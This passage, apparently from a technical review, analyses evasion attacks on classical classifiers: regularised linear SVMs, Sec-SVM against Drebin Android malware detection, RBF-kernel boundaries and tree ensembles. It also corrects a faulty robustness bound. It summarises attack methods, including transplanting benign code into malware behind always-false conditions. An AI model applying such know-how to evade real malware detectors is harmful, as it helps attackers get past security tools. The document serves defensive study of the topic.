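(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞,

with ρ between 0 and 1. The name comes from the two-feature case, where the weight vectors with a penalty of 1 form an octagon. A larger ρ gives more even weights, and a smaller ρ gives more zeros. At ρ = 2/3, the weights (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a penalty of 2. The weights (1.41, 1.41, 0, 0), which have the same L2 length, have a penalty of only 1.89. They need half the storage of the even weights, and the file with a score of 2 is at an L1 distance of 1.41, between the two extremes.

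### Experiments with digits, spam and PDFs

Russu tested the pairings on spam and on handwritten digits, with 8 as the legitimate class and 9 as the malicious one. The digit experiment used 500 images of each class and the spam experiment 2,500 emails of each class, half of them for training. The attacker had complete knowledge of the classifier. Russu compared the standard and the infinity-norm SVM, each with equal and with unequal costs, and measured the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

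The infinity-norm SVM resisted sparse attacks much better than the standard SVM on both tasks. Under dense attacks, which Russu tried only on the digits, the standard SVM resisted better. Unequal costs helped only slightly, because it was hard to gain security while keeping false alarms at 1%.

One image of a 9 illustrates the reversal. The sparse attack had a total budget of 3,000 grey levels, enough to turn about twelve pixels from black to white. It lowered the score to −0.216 on the standard SVM, which then misclassified the image as an 8, but only to 0.112 on the infinity-norm SVM. The dense attack had an L2 budget of 250, or about nine grey levels per pixel if spread evenly. After this attack, the score was still positive on the standard SVM, at 0.213, but fell to −0.163 on the infinity-norm SVM. Unequal costs raised all four scores without changing a label.

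A second set of experiments, which both Russu and Demontis and colleagues report, compared five penalties. The fifth, besides those already described, was the elastic net, a mixture of the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm. They again drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples for each task and used half for training. The spam filter recorded the presence or absence of 200 words. For PDFs, the attacker could only add keywords, up to the largest count seen in training. (Demontis and colleagues describe 114 keyword counts as features, while Russu describes a selection of 100 features from a different dataset.) They chose each classifier's settings to maximise a weighted sum of accuracy, evenness and the share of zero weights. The resulting weights differed widely:

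| Penalty | Spam: zero weights | Spam: evenness E | PDF: zero weights | PDF: evenness E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (standard SVM) | 0% | 37% | 0% | 47% |
| L-infinity | 4% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| L1 | 86% | 4% | 91% | 2% |
| Elastic net | 67% | 6% | 55% | 13% |
| Octagonal | 12% | 88% | 69% | 29% |

The attacks on spam and PDFs were all sparse, and the infinity-norm SVM resisted them best on both tasks. The octagonal SVM looked like a reasonable compromise, but only the PDF results test this well. On PDFs, it set 69% of the weights to zero and still resisted attack better than the standard SVM. On spam, the chosen settings treated even weights as twice as important as zero weights, and the result was close to an infinity-norm SVM, with only 12% of the weights at zero.

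The PDF results also show a weakness in E as a measure of security. The octagonal SVM had less even weights than the standard SVM (29% against 47%) but was harder to evade. Demontis and colleagues explain that the attacker could only add keywords, whereas E covers changes in both directions. When keywords can only be added, the L1 distance depends on the most negative weight, and unevenness among the positive weights has no effect.

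They also attacked a single image of a 9 under all five penalties, with a sparse budget of 2,000 grey levels or the same dense budget as before:

| Penalty | Score after sparse attack | Score after dense attack |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (standard SVM) | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| L-infinity | 1.1 | −0.84 |
| L1 | −4.2 | −0.083 |
| Elastic net | −0.68 | 1.8 |
| Octagonal | 0.032 | −0.11 |

Only the signs can be compared between rows, because each classifier has its own scale. No classifier withstood both attacks. The L1-penalised classifier withstood neither, and Kantchelian and colleagues also found L1-regularised logistic regression brittle on digits. The L1 penalty suits defence against L-infinity attacks, which these experiments did not include.

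### Bounded weights in an Android malware detector

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, applied the idea to a much larger problem, detecting Android malware with Drebin. Drebin, which can run on the phone, inspects an app without executing it and records which features it has, such as requested permissions, calls to system functions and network addresses. A linear SVM then scores the app. Because all features are binary, the attacker's L1 budget is the number of features they can change.

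Their method, Sec-SVM, trains a standard SVM but keeps every weight between a lower and an upper bound. Changing K features can lower the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights, which is at most K‖w‖∞. Capping the weights therefore forces the attacker to change more features. The cap has much the same effect as an L-infinity penalty, but it also lets the designer set different bounds for different features, for instance based on how easily an attacker can change them.

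The dataset contained 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. Each of ten runs used 30,000 randomly chosen apps for training and kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features. The bounds were chosen to maximise a combination of detection without attack and detection under simulated attack. The attacker knew all the weights and changed the features with the largest weights first. The attacker could add features to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions, but could not remove them, because that would break the app.

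At a 1% false alarm rate, changing two features was enough to lower the standard SVM's detection rate to 60%, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen changes. Much of the difference is due to the largest weights, because a single change could lower the standard SVM's score by about 2.5 but Sec-SVM's by only about 0.5. A third detector, which averaged 50 SVMs trained on random subsets of the apps and features, had a largest weight of about 1 and was also easier to evade than Sec-SVM. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the others.

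The best attack on the standard SVM mostly added features that were rare in malware and had large negative weights. The best attack on Sec-SVM, which ended up with smaller weights on benign features than on malicious ones, more often removed features that were common in malware. Demontis and colleagues argue that removing features safely is harder, since a mistake in editing the code can stop the app from running.

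Bounded weights do not help once the attacker can change many features. In a separate test, an attacker who did not know the weights made malicious apps resemble benign ones. After enough changes, the two groups had nearly the same feature frequencies, and no classifier could have told them apart on those features.

### Testing the defence with working apps

All these results count changes in feature space. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, built actual apps to evade Drebin and Sec-SVM. For each of the 500 features that counted most towards a benign label, they searched benign apps for up to five pieces of code containing the feature, along with any other code it needed. They transplanted pieces of this code into malware. Each piece sits behind a condition that is always false, but that automated code analysis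 cannot easily recognise as false, so the new code never runs and the malware behaves as before.

Transplanted code carries other features besides the one the attacker wants, and these may make the app look more benign or more malicious. The attack therefore ranks pieces of code by their total effect on the score and adds them in that order until the classifier labels the app benign. It rejects any piece that would add more than one new permission or any dangerous permission.

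The dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and the attacker again knew the classifier completely. Against both the standard SVM and Sec-SVM, the attack succeeded on every malicious app that the detector had caught, excluding apps on which the code-analysis tool crashed. This held even when the attacker aimed for a score well inside the benign range. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. The modified apps installed and started on an emulator, though Pierazzi and colleagues could not test every function.

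The Android study limited the number of changes, whereas here the attacker could keep adding code, so the two results do not contradict each other. Sec-SVM still forced the attacker to change more features, but the extra features hardly showed in the finished apps. The apps' general statistics differed little between the two detectors and mostly stayed within the range of benign apps. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates how much protection Sec-SVM gives.

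One possible reason is that a sparse attack is usually measured by how many features it changes, whereas a piece of code can switch on many features in one operation. Suppose a piece adds four features. It lowers the score by 2 if their weights are (−2, 0, 0, 0), and by 4 if they are (−1, −1, −1, −1). Even weights are the right defence when each feature change counts separately, but they can be the wrong one when features come in bundles, because a bundle acts like a small dense attack.

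Sec-SVM also seemed to lose more detection in this test. Before any attack, it caught 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (69%), compared with 5,330 (90%) for the standard SVM. Pierazzi and colleagues capped the weights at 0.25, about half the largest weight in the earlier study. The two counts were also not compared at a fixed false-alarm rate, so they may overstate the loss, although Sec-SVM's overall detection performance was lower too.

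Another defence they discuss is to allow no feature to lower the score. For a linear detector, this means having no negative weights, so an attacker who can only add features cannot evade it. Incer and colleagues had tried such monotonic classifiers on Windows malware, but the detection rate fell by 13% on average and false alarms were frequent. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker starts from a malicious app. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead transplant a small piece of malicious code into a benign app, but leave open whether that would get past a monotonic classifier.

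## RBF-kernel boundaries: how a region is closed and which class is inside

A linear classifier leaves the attacker an unbounded legitimate region. An SVM with an RBF kernel can bound that region, so that only inputs near the legitimate training data are accepted. It can just as well enclose the malicious class and accept everything else. The sign of the bias b determines which class is enclosed.

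### The score far from the data

In the score of an RBF-kernel SVM, each support vector xᵢ adds or subtracts αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), and the bias b comes on top. Suppose that x lies at a distance of at least D from every support vector. No exponential can then exceed exp(−γD²), so

|g(x) − b| ≤ exp(−γD²) × Σᵢ αᵢ.

As D grows, the right-hand side falls to zero and g approaches b in every direction. If b is positive, everything far from the data is classified as malicious, and the boundary encloses the legitimate class. If b is negative, the boundary encloses the malicious class, and an attacker can evade detection by moving far from all the data. If b is exactly zero, the exponential terms determine the label however small they are, and the boundary may not enclose either class.

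For positive b, the same reasoning shows how close an evasion has to come to legitimate data. A negative score requires the legitimate support vectors to contribute more than b in total. If their coefficients add up to A, at least one of them must lie within

√(ln(A/b)/γ)

of the altered file. With A = 1, b = 0.1 and γ = 1, that is 1.52. The attacker has to imitate some legitimate training file at least that closely, and merely moving away from known malware no longer works. Russu recommends enclosing the legitimate class for this reason.

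### One feature and two support vectors

Take a single feature, a malicious support vector at 0 and a legitimate one at 2:

g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 2)²) + b.

With b = 0.1, the score is negative only between about 1.07 and 3.52, so the legitimate class is inside. With b = −0.1, the score is positive only between about −1.52 and 0.93, so the malicious class is inside.

When b = −0.1, an attacker who starts at x = 0 can cross the boundary at −1.52 on the left or at 0.93 on the right. When b = 0.1, there is no crossing on the left, because the score there never drops below 0.1. The right crossing, which was already the closer one, moves from 0.93 to 1.07. Changing which class is enclosed therefore removes one direction of escape but lengthens the minimal perturbation by only 15%.

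It also limits how much a larger budget helps. A linear classifier's score keeps falling as the attacker moves farther in the same direction. Here, with b = 0.1, the score reaches its minimum of −0.88 just beyond x = 2, and an attacker who goes past x = 3.52 is detected again.

With more features, enclosure can matter much more. Suppose that the detector also has many features that are zero in every training file, such as counts of keywords that none of those files contained. A linear SVM gives them zero weight, so changing them achieves nothing. In an RBF-kernel SVM, changing them increases the distance to every support vector at once. If the attacker starts at x = 0 and makes a change of length t in these features alone, the score becomes

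0.98 exp(−t²) + b.

With b = −0.1, the file passes once t exceeds 1.51. A dense attacker can reach that length by changing 230 unused features by 0.1 each. With b = 0.1, changing unused features never works, and the attacker has to change the original feature by 1.07. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker therefore needs a maximum change per feature more than ten times as large when b = 0.1, although the sign of b hardly affected the one-feature detector.

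### Where the bias comes from

SVM training sets b together with the coefficients, without regard to which class ends up inside. An extreme case shows what can drive it. Let the kernel be so narrow that the training points hardly influence one another, and let the penalty for errors be high enough for the SVM to fit all of them. Every malicious training point then scores exactly 1 and every legitimate one −1, which makes the coefficients 1 − b and 1 + b. Training also forces the coefficients of the two classes to have the same total. With n₊ malicious and n₋ legitimate points, n₊(1 − b) = n₋(1 + b), and hence

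b = (n₊ − n₋)/(n₊ + n₋).

With 100 malicious and 900 legitimate files, b is −0.8, and the detector classifies any file unlike its training data as legitimate. Such proportions are common in security; the Android collection used to test Sec-SVM had more than twenty benign apps for every malicious one. Wider kernels overlap, so the formula no longer holds, but nothing in the training procedure makes b positive even then.

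The operator can change b afterwards by moving the threshold, and the adjusted b determines which class is enclosed. In the one-feature example, adding 0.2 to every score changes b from −0.1 to 0.1 and swaps the enclosed class. Operators usually choose the threshold to meet a false-alarm limit, though, and a strict limit lowers b.

### Advice derived from a faulty bound

*Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (Russu, Demontis and colleagues, 2016) recommends choosing the kernel carefully, weighting the two kinds of error unequally and adjusting kernel parameters so that the boundary better encloses the legitimate data. More specifically, Russu's thesis recommends a Gaussian kernel against dense attacks and a Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖₁), against sparse ones. It also suggests a smaller γ and a lower penalty for errors on malicious training files.

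The thesis derives this from an upper limit on how far an attack can lower the score. Write cᵢ = αᵢyᵢ for the signed coefficients and k for the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, the claim is

g(x) − g(x′) ≤ Σᵢ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ) × (1 − exp(−γ‖x′ − x‖²)).

This cannot be right. The last factor is less than 1 and the sum equals g(x) − b, which would mean that no attack could push a malicious file's score from above b to below b. With b = 0.1, the one-feature detector would be impossible to evade, yet the point x = 2 scores −0.88.

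The derivation goes wrong in two places. It first assumes that

k(x′, xᵢ) ≥ k(x′, x) × k(x, xᵢ),

citing the triangle inequality. For the Gaussian kernel this would require the squared distance from x′ to xᵢ to be at most the sum of the squared distances from x′ to x and from x to xᵢ. The triangle inequality applies to distances, and squaring breaks it. Put a support vector at −1 and let the attacker move from 0 to 1. The squared distance from the support vector is now 4, whereas the two squared steps add up to only 2. With γ = 1, the kernel value is 0.018, well below the supposed minimum of 0.135. The assumption fails in particular when the attacker moves straight away from a support vector, as an evading attacker would from a malicious one.

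The second error is to apply the inequality to every term of the sum. Legitimate support vectors have negative coefficients, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The bound therefore leaves out the attacker's gain from approaching legitimate data. This error affects the Laplacian kernel too, although the first step is valid there. If both exponentials in the example are Laplacian, x = 2 scores −0.76 with b = 0.1, again below the supposed floor.

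The function g still converges to b because the kernel decays with distance. The recommendations on width, costs and kernel type need separate justification.

### Kernel width

A larger γ makes every hill and hollow in the score narrower. If the coefficients and the bias stay the same, this shrinks whichever region is enclosed. In the one-feature example:

| γ | Legitimate region, b = 0.1 | Shortest exit from 0 | Malicious region, b = −0.1 | Shortest exit from 0 |
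|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.07, 3.52) | 1.07 | (−1.52, 0.93) | 0.93 |
| 4 | (1.24, 2.76) | 1.24 | (−0.76, 0.76) | 0.76 |

Narrowing the kernel makes evasion harder if the legitimate class is inside the closed region and easier if the malicious class is inside. In the first case, it also causes more false alarms. For example, a legitimate file at x = 3 passes with γ = 1 but is flagged with γ = 4.

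Russu prefers a smaller γ because it gives smoother functions. A smaller γ does make each kernel term smoother, since the term's steepest slope is about 0.86√γ, but training offsets this with larger coefficients. An SVM that fits the two points at 0 and 2 exactly, with scores of 1 and −1, needs coefficients of 1.02 when γ = 1 and 25.5 when γ = 0.01. In both cases the score falls by 2 over a distance of 2. With a very wide kernel (small γ), it falls almost in a straight line, so the SVM is nearly a linear classifier between the two points.

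The thesis also considers giving each class its own width, with a smaller γ for the malicious support vectors. This can enclose the legitimate class without any help from the bias, because the wider malicious hills outlast the narrower legitimate hollows. For

g(x) = exp(−0.5x²) − exp(−(x − 2)²),

the legitimate region runs from 1.17 to 6.83, whereas with equal widths and no bias it would run from 1 to infinity. Mixing widths makes the kernel asymmetric, which ordinary SVM training does not allow. Russu gets round this by computing each file's similarity to every training file and training a linear SVM on those similarities.

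### Unequal costs for errors

An SVM's penalty for an error on a training point is also the upper limit on that point's coefficient. Russu reasons that a lower penalty for malicious points will lower their coefficients and so reduce how far an attack can move the score. For a linear classifier, the usual advice is instead to raise the penalty for missed malware.

Suppose, for example, that the kernel is narrow, the classes are equally large, and the penalty caps malicious coefficients at 0.5. The two classes' coefficients must have the same total, so the legitimate ones are also 0.5. Legitimate points still score −1, so b = −0.5 and the boundary encloses the malicious class, the opposite of what Russu wants. Capping the legitimate coefficients instead gives b = 0.5 and encloses the legitimate class. The two detectors differ only by a constant, so they become identical once the operator resets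 both thresholds for the same false-alarm rate.

With wider kernels, unequal penalties can change the boundary's shape as well as its position, and the effect depends on the data. Russu acknowledges this, noting that the rule tying the coefficients together and a later adjustment of b both make it hard to generalize, and that quite different penalties may work better in such cases.

### Gaussian or Laplacian kernel

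The case for matching the kernel to the attack is sounder. The changes (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both total 4, and under the Laplacian kernel both leave the altered file with a similarity of exp(−4γ) to the original. Under the Gaussian kernel, the similarity is exp(−16γ) for the concentrated change and exp(−4γ) for the spread-out one. A sparse attacker with a fixed L1 budget can therefore reduce the Gaussian similarity more by concentrating the change. A dense attacker with a fixed L2 budget can reduce the Laplacian similarity more by spreading the change out. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same Euclidean length, but the second is twice as large under the Laplacian kernel.

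For the Laplacian kernel, a repaired version of Russu's bound makes the argument precise. Let P be the malicious support vectors' total contribution to the score at x and N the size of the legitimate ones' contribution, so that g(x) = P − N + b. By the triangle inequality, a change of L1 size s can shrink each malicious term by at most a factor of exp(−γs) and enlarge each legitimate term by at most exp(γs). Hence

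g(x′) ≥ P exp(−γs) − N exp(γs) + b.

The file cannot evade as long as the right-hand side stays positive. In the one-feature example with Laplacian kernels, γ = 1 and b = 0.1, this guarantee lasts until s = 1.14, which is exactly where the boundary lies. The two match because a step to the right moves the file away from the malicious support vector and towards the legitimate one, both at the full rate. With many support vectors in different directions, no single change can move the file at the full rate away from every malicious one and towards every legitimate one, so the bound becomes pessimistic.

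The Laplacian kernel is not always better against sparse attacks. Its γ has a different unit from the Gaussian kernel's, and training produces different coefficients for each kernel. When every feature is either 0 or 1, the two kernels are identical for the same γ, because the squared Euclidean distance and the L1 distance both equal the number of differing features.

### A bound that holds for the Gaussian kernel

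Xu and colleagues extended their theorem on robust training to kernels by letting the adversary move training points in the space that the kernel defines. Russu objects that evasion attackers change the input, and that a sparse change to the input can become a dense one in kernel space. A short calculation relates the Euclidean length of a change in the input to its length in kernel space.

A Gaussian kernel is an inner product, k(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z), where φ maps each input to a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Since k(x, x) = 1, all these vectors have length 1. The score is linear in them: g(x) = f·φ(x) + b, with f = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢφ(xᵢ). If the attacker makes a change of L2 length r, the squared distance between φ(x) and φ(x′) is

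k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) = 2 − 2exp(−γr²).

An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

|g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(2 − 2exp(−γr²)).

The norm can be computed from the trained model as ‖f‖² = Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). The argument holds even when some coefficients are negative, because it applies to f as a whole.

Setting the right-hand side equal to g(x) gives a radius within which a malicious file cannot evade:

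r = √( −ln(1 − g(x)²/(2‖f‖²)) / γ ).

The logarithm is defined for any detector that accepts at least one input. In the one-feature example, ‖f‖ is 1.40. With b = 0.1, the file at x = 0 scores 1.08 and has a guaranteed radius of 0.59, compared with a true distance of 1.07. With b = −0.1, the radius is 0.47 and the true distance is 0.93. The guarantee also covers sparse attacks whose L1 size is below the radius, because a change's L2 length never exceeds its L1 size. If an attack can change each of d features by at most ε (an L-infinity limit), the guarantee holds when ε√d is below the radius.

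Ordinary SVM training penalises ‖f‖, so it works towards this guarantee. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) also trains kernel methods against an adversary, but its statistical results are for an adversary whose budget shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training points. An evasion attacker's budget does not shrink when the defender collects more data.

The formula also clarifies what a smaller γ achieves. Take the SVM that fits the points at 0 and 2 exactly. By symmetry b = 0, and the boundary lies at x = 1 for every γ:

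| γ | Coefficients | ‖f‖ | Guaranteed radius at x = 0 | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.5 | 7.14 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.43 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.27 | 1 |

A wider kernel brings the guaranteed radius closer to the true distance, but it doesn't change how hard the detector is to evade. A defender who chose γ by the guaranteed radius alone would wrongly take a larger radius as evidence of a safer detector.

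### Other guarantees and how tight they are

The kernel-space bound uses one norm for the whole function, so a steep stretch anywhere weakens it everywhere. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, look only at the slope near the input. For a two-class score, their theorem guarantees the label within the radius

max over R of min( g(x) / G(R), R ),

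where G(R) is the largest dual norm of the gradient of g within a distance R of x. An attacker who stays inside that ball cannot lower the score faster than G(R) per unit of movement. The outer maximum picks the most useful ball, since a larger one allows longer changes but may contain steeper slopes. For a linear classifier, G is the same everywhere and the result is the exact distance.

For a Gaussian kernel, finding G(R) is a hard search in many dimensions, so Hein and Andriushchenko bound it from above, for L2 attacks, by taking the worst case separately for each pair of training points. They acknowledge that the bound is not very tight, because no single point in the ball can be the worst case for every pair.

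RBF networks have the same kind of surface as an RBF-kernel SVM, with learned centres in place of support vectors. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, derive guarantees for a version whose weights behave like probabilities. Their proof avoids both of the thesis's errors. It lets the terms in favour of the correct class shrink while those against it grow, as in the repaired Laplacian bound. When it squares the triangle inequality, it also keeps the cross term:

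‖x′ − xᵢ‖² ≤ ‖x − xᵢ‖² + 2r‖x − xᵢ‖ + r².

The guarantee treats all centres alike by replacing each distance ‖x − xᵢ‖ with β, the distance from the input x to the farthest centre. It allows a change of 3r² + 2βr in every squared distance, to cover both growth and shrinkage. The farthest centre therefore weakens the guarantee, even if it contributes almost nothing to the score.

The one-feature detector, with γ = 1 and b = 0.1, allows a direct comparison at x = 0:

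| Method | Radius |
|---|---|
| True minimal perturbation | 1.07 |
| Local slope, with G(R) computed exactly | 0.77 |
| Local slope, with the pairwise formula of Hein and Andriushchenko | 0.63 |
| Kernel-space norm | 0.59 |
| Steps of Saralajew and colleagues | 0.44 |

All four guarantees are valid but conservative. Their order could change with thousands of support vectors, because the pairwise formula is far looser with that many than with two.

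On real images, the kernel formula gives a very loose guarantee. Hein and Andriushchenko trained Gaussian-kernel classifiers on MNIST, replacing the usual penalty on ‖f‖ with a penalty on the slopes of the score differences at the training points. Test error fell, and their attack needed larger changes to succeed. But the guaranteed radii were smaller than those for neural networks with one hidden layer, which they attribute mainly to the loose kernel formula. Computing the guarantees took so much computer time that they did it only for the best setting of each method.

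Saralajew and colleagues give both sides of the gap for MNIST at an L2 budget of 1, using models with 20 centres or prototypes. They attacked the models with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, and counted how many test images their theorem could certify:

| Model | Accuracy | Withstood AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RBF network | 92.2% | 61.9% | not available |
| Probability-weighted network | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
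| The same, trained to enlarge the certificate | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
| Nearest-prototype classifier | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |

For the third model, true robust accuracy lies between 15.2%, the certified share, and 62.8%, the accuracy under AutoAttack. Training for the certificate raised the certified share from almost nothing, but AutoAttack succeeded more often than it did without that training. A model can therefore have a larger certificate even though its boundary is closer to the inputs in practice. However, the attack results are only upper limits on robust accuracy, and gradient attacks can stall on the nearly flat parts of an RBF surface. Saralajew and colleagues find it unclear why even the models without special training withstood the attacks so well.

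The nearest-prototype classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest stored example, had the largest share of certified inputs and one of the lowest accuracies. Its certificate needs only the difference between two distances, so repeated use of the triangle inequality loosens it less.

### The experiment with PDF malware

Russu compared three SVMs with Laplacian kernels on malicious PDF files under sparse attacks. One was standard, one had different error penalties for the two classes, and one had a different kernel width, set by γ, for each class. Each used 100 selected features and was trained on 5,000 files and tested on another 5,000. Russu measured the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate for attack budgets up to 100, averaged over five random splits.

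Both modified SVMs resisted the attack better than the standard one, and unequal costs worked better than unequal widths. All three had the same false-alarm rate, so a threshold shift alone cannot explain the gain. Unequal costs must have changed the shape of the score here.

The result supports the advice on costs and widths more than it supports the theory behind that advice. Russu chose the parameters by simulating attacks on part of the training data, and the modified SVMs had an extra parameter to adjust. Some of their advantage may come from that tuning, which would have picked a helpful direction of imbalance whatever the bound predicted. Russu also describes the simulations as computationally demanding, which works against the thesis's aim of secure classifiers that take no more computation to train than ordinary ones.

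The recommendation with the clearest geometric argument is to use a Laplacian kernel rather than a Gaussian one against sparse attacks. The experiment did not test this, because it did not include a Gaussian kernel.

### Low confidence and wrong labels

Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked an RBF network on MNIST, changing every pixel by 0.25 as they had against linear and deep models. The network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, while their deep network misclassified 89.4%. Its average confidence in these wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered test images. They describe RBF networks as naturally immune to adversarial examples in the sense that the networks have low confidence when fooled.

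This is a weaker property than resisting evasion, since more than half of the labels were still wrong. Far from every centre, an RBF network has little evidence for any class. Saralajew and colleagues cite a proof that if the network converts its scores into probabilities that sum to one, these become uniform there. With ten digits, each gets about 10%, and the network picks the one with the slightly higher probability. A two-class SVM labels such inputs by the sign of b, however weak the evidence. If b = −0.1, a malicious file far from all the data scores about −0.1 and is labelled benign.

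Low confidence protects a system only if the operator acts on it, for instance by sending uncertain files to an analyst. If the operator of the one-feature detector with b = −0.1 accepts only files that score below −0.5, the effect is the same as raising b to 0.4. The accepted region shrinks to between 1.28 and 2.96, and an attacker starting at 0 has to move 1.28 instead of 0.93. Distant files no longer pass, but neither do legitimate files at 1.2 or 3. Refusing uncertain inputs is thus another way to enclose the legitimate class, and it causes the same false alarms.

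An attacker can still move close to legitimate data and obtain a confident wrong label. With b = −0.1, the point x = 2 scores −1.08, well past the stricter threshold. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) regard an attack that turns one confident label into another as the main threat. They bound such attacks over the whole input domain for Gaussian process classifiers, which are probabilistic models also built from kernels. The bound is useful where someone checks the uncertain cases, but it does not protect a detector that must label every file against evasions that end in the uncertain region.

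## Tree boundaries: boxes, thresholds and the nearest leaf

The score of a tree ensemble is constant inside boxes and jumps at their edges, whereas the score of an RBF-kernel SVM changes smoothly. The nearest evasion therefore lies at the edge of the nearest box with a negative score. For one tree, we can find it by checking each leaf once. In an ensemble, the boxes of different trees cut one another into so many pieces that no known method can search them quickly in every case.

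### Boxes with constant scores

Each test in a decision tree cuts the feature space along a plane at right angles to the axis of the tested feature. The tests on the way to a leaf confine each feature to an interval. The inputs that reach the leaf therefore form a box,

B = [l₁, u₁) × … × [l_d, u_d),

where l_j or u_j is infinite if no test on the path limits feature j on that side. The boxes of one tree fill the whole space without overlapping.

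Kantchelian and colleagues explain their method with a small tree that has two features and four leaves. It tests x₁ < 2 first, then x₁ < 1 on one branch and x₂ < 1 on the other. With the signs reversed, so that a positive score means malicious, the leaves are:

| Leaf | Box | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ < 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 ≤ x₁ < 2 | −1 |
| C | x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ < 1 | 1 |
| D | x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≥ 1 | −2 |

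(Their figure and their equations disagree about the sign of leaf C. The table follows the equations.)

The score of an ensemble stays constant while the input stays in the same leaf of every tree. The regions of an ensemble are therefore intersections of boxes, which are also boxes. If the trees use m_j different thresholds on feature j, these thresholds divide the space into (m₁ + 1)(m₂ + 1)…(m_d + 1) cells. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used ensembles of 10 to 100 trees trained on ten datasets, and the largest, for MNIST digits, had 4,597 thresholds. An even spread over the 784 pixels would put about six on each and produce 7⁷⁸⁴ cells, a 663-digit number.

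### The nearest leaf of a single tree

For one tree, the minimal perturbation is the distance to the nearest box with the other label. The smallest change that moves an input x into a given box can be worked out feature by feature:

- δ_j = 0 if x_j already lies in the interval [l_j, u_j),
- δ_j = l_j − x_j if x_j lies below it,
- δ_j = u_j − x_j if x_j lies above it.

The box does not include its upper edge, so in the last case the attacker must move slightly further. The size of δ under the chosen norm is the distance to the box. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute this distance for every leaf with the other label and take the smallest. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree. They used the L-infinity norm. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps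 and Trees*, showed that the same procedure works for the other norms.

A file at (0, 3) falls in leaf A of the example tree and scores 2. The legitimate leaves are B and D. The file reaches B with the change (1, 0) and D with (2, 0), so its minimal perturbation is 1 under every norm. In larger trees, the nearest box can depend on the norm. A box that requires the change (3, 0) is nearer under L1 than one requiring (2, 2), but farther under L2 and L-infinity.

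Single trees are particularly weak against attacks that change few features. Two leaves under the same final test differ only in the range of one feature. Unless that test is redundant, the leaves have different labels, so an attacker can change the predicted label by changing that feature alone. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) tested many small, accurate trees on three datasets about credit and criminal justice, all with binary features. Flipping one feature per record lowered accuracy by at least 60 percentage points for all but one tree.

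### Outer boxes without an end

A tree has finitely many thresholds, so moving a feature further past its outermost threshold does not change the tree's output. In the example, leaf D contains every file with x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≥ 1, however large the two values are. An attacker who overshoots stays on the legitimate side, as with a linear classifier, but the score remains at −2, so a larger budget does not make the evasion more confident.

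A tree can enclose a class. For example, four tests are enough to accept only files with 1 ≤ x₁ < 2 and 1 ≤ x₂ < 2. But ordinary training adds tests to separate training points, so it doesn't add any just to close off the empty space beyond them. The labels at the edge of the data continue outwards and can differ by direction. In an RBF-kernel SVM, by contrast, the bias b sets one label for everything far away.

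Changing features that are unused in the training data can be enough to evade an RBF-kernel SVM, but it has no effect on a tree ensemble if no tree tests those features.

### Why thresholds end up close to inputs

Most training algorithms build a tree greedily. At each node, they compare possible features and thresholds and choose the split that leaves the two sides purest, meaning closest to containing a single class each. The choice does not depend on how far the threshold is from the data.

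Suppose the first feature separates the training files perfectly, with legitimate files at 0.49 or below and malicious files at 0.51 or above. The second feature is 0.1 for legitimate files and 0.9 for malicious ones, except for one file that has the other class's value. A split chosen for purity would use the first feature, even though any threshold that separates the classes there is at most 0.01 from the nearest file. A threshold of 0.5 on the second feature would be 0.4 from every file. A linear SVM would weigh that wider margin against the single error, but the purity criterion doesn't take the margin into account.

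Each split can add another threshold close to the data. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, looked for the L-infinity budget at which attacks succeed on about a tenth of the inputs that a random forest otherwise gets right. On their larger or more complex datasets, this budget tended to shrink as the trees got deeper. On a small dataset it showed no clear trend, and adding trees made little difference once the forest was large enough.

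An ensemble also has many thresholds that a small change can cross. If the 4,597 thresholds of the MNIST ensemble were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an attacker who could move every pixel by 0.01 in either direction would have about 92 of them in range. Crossing one threshold affects only a few trees, but an attacker who changes many pixels can cross thresholds on many of them at once.

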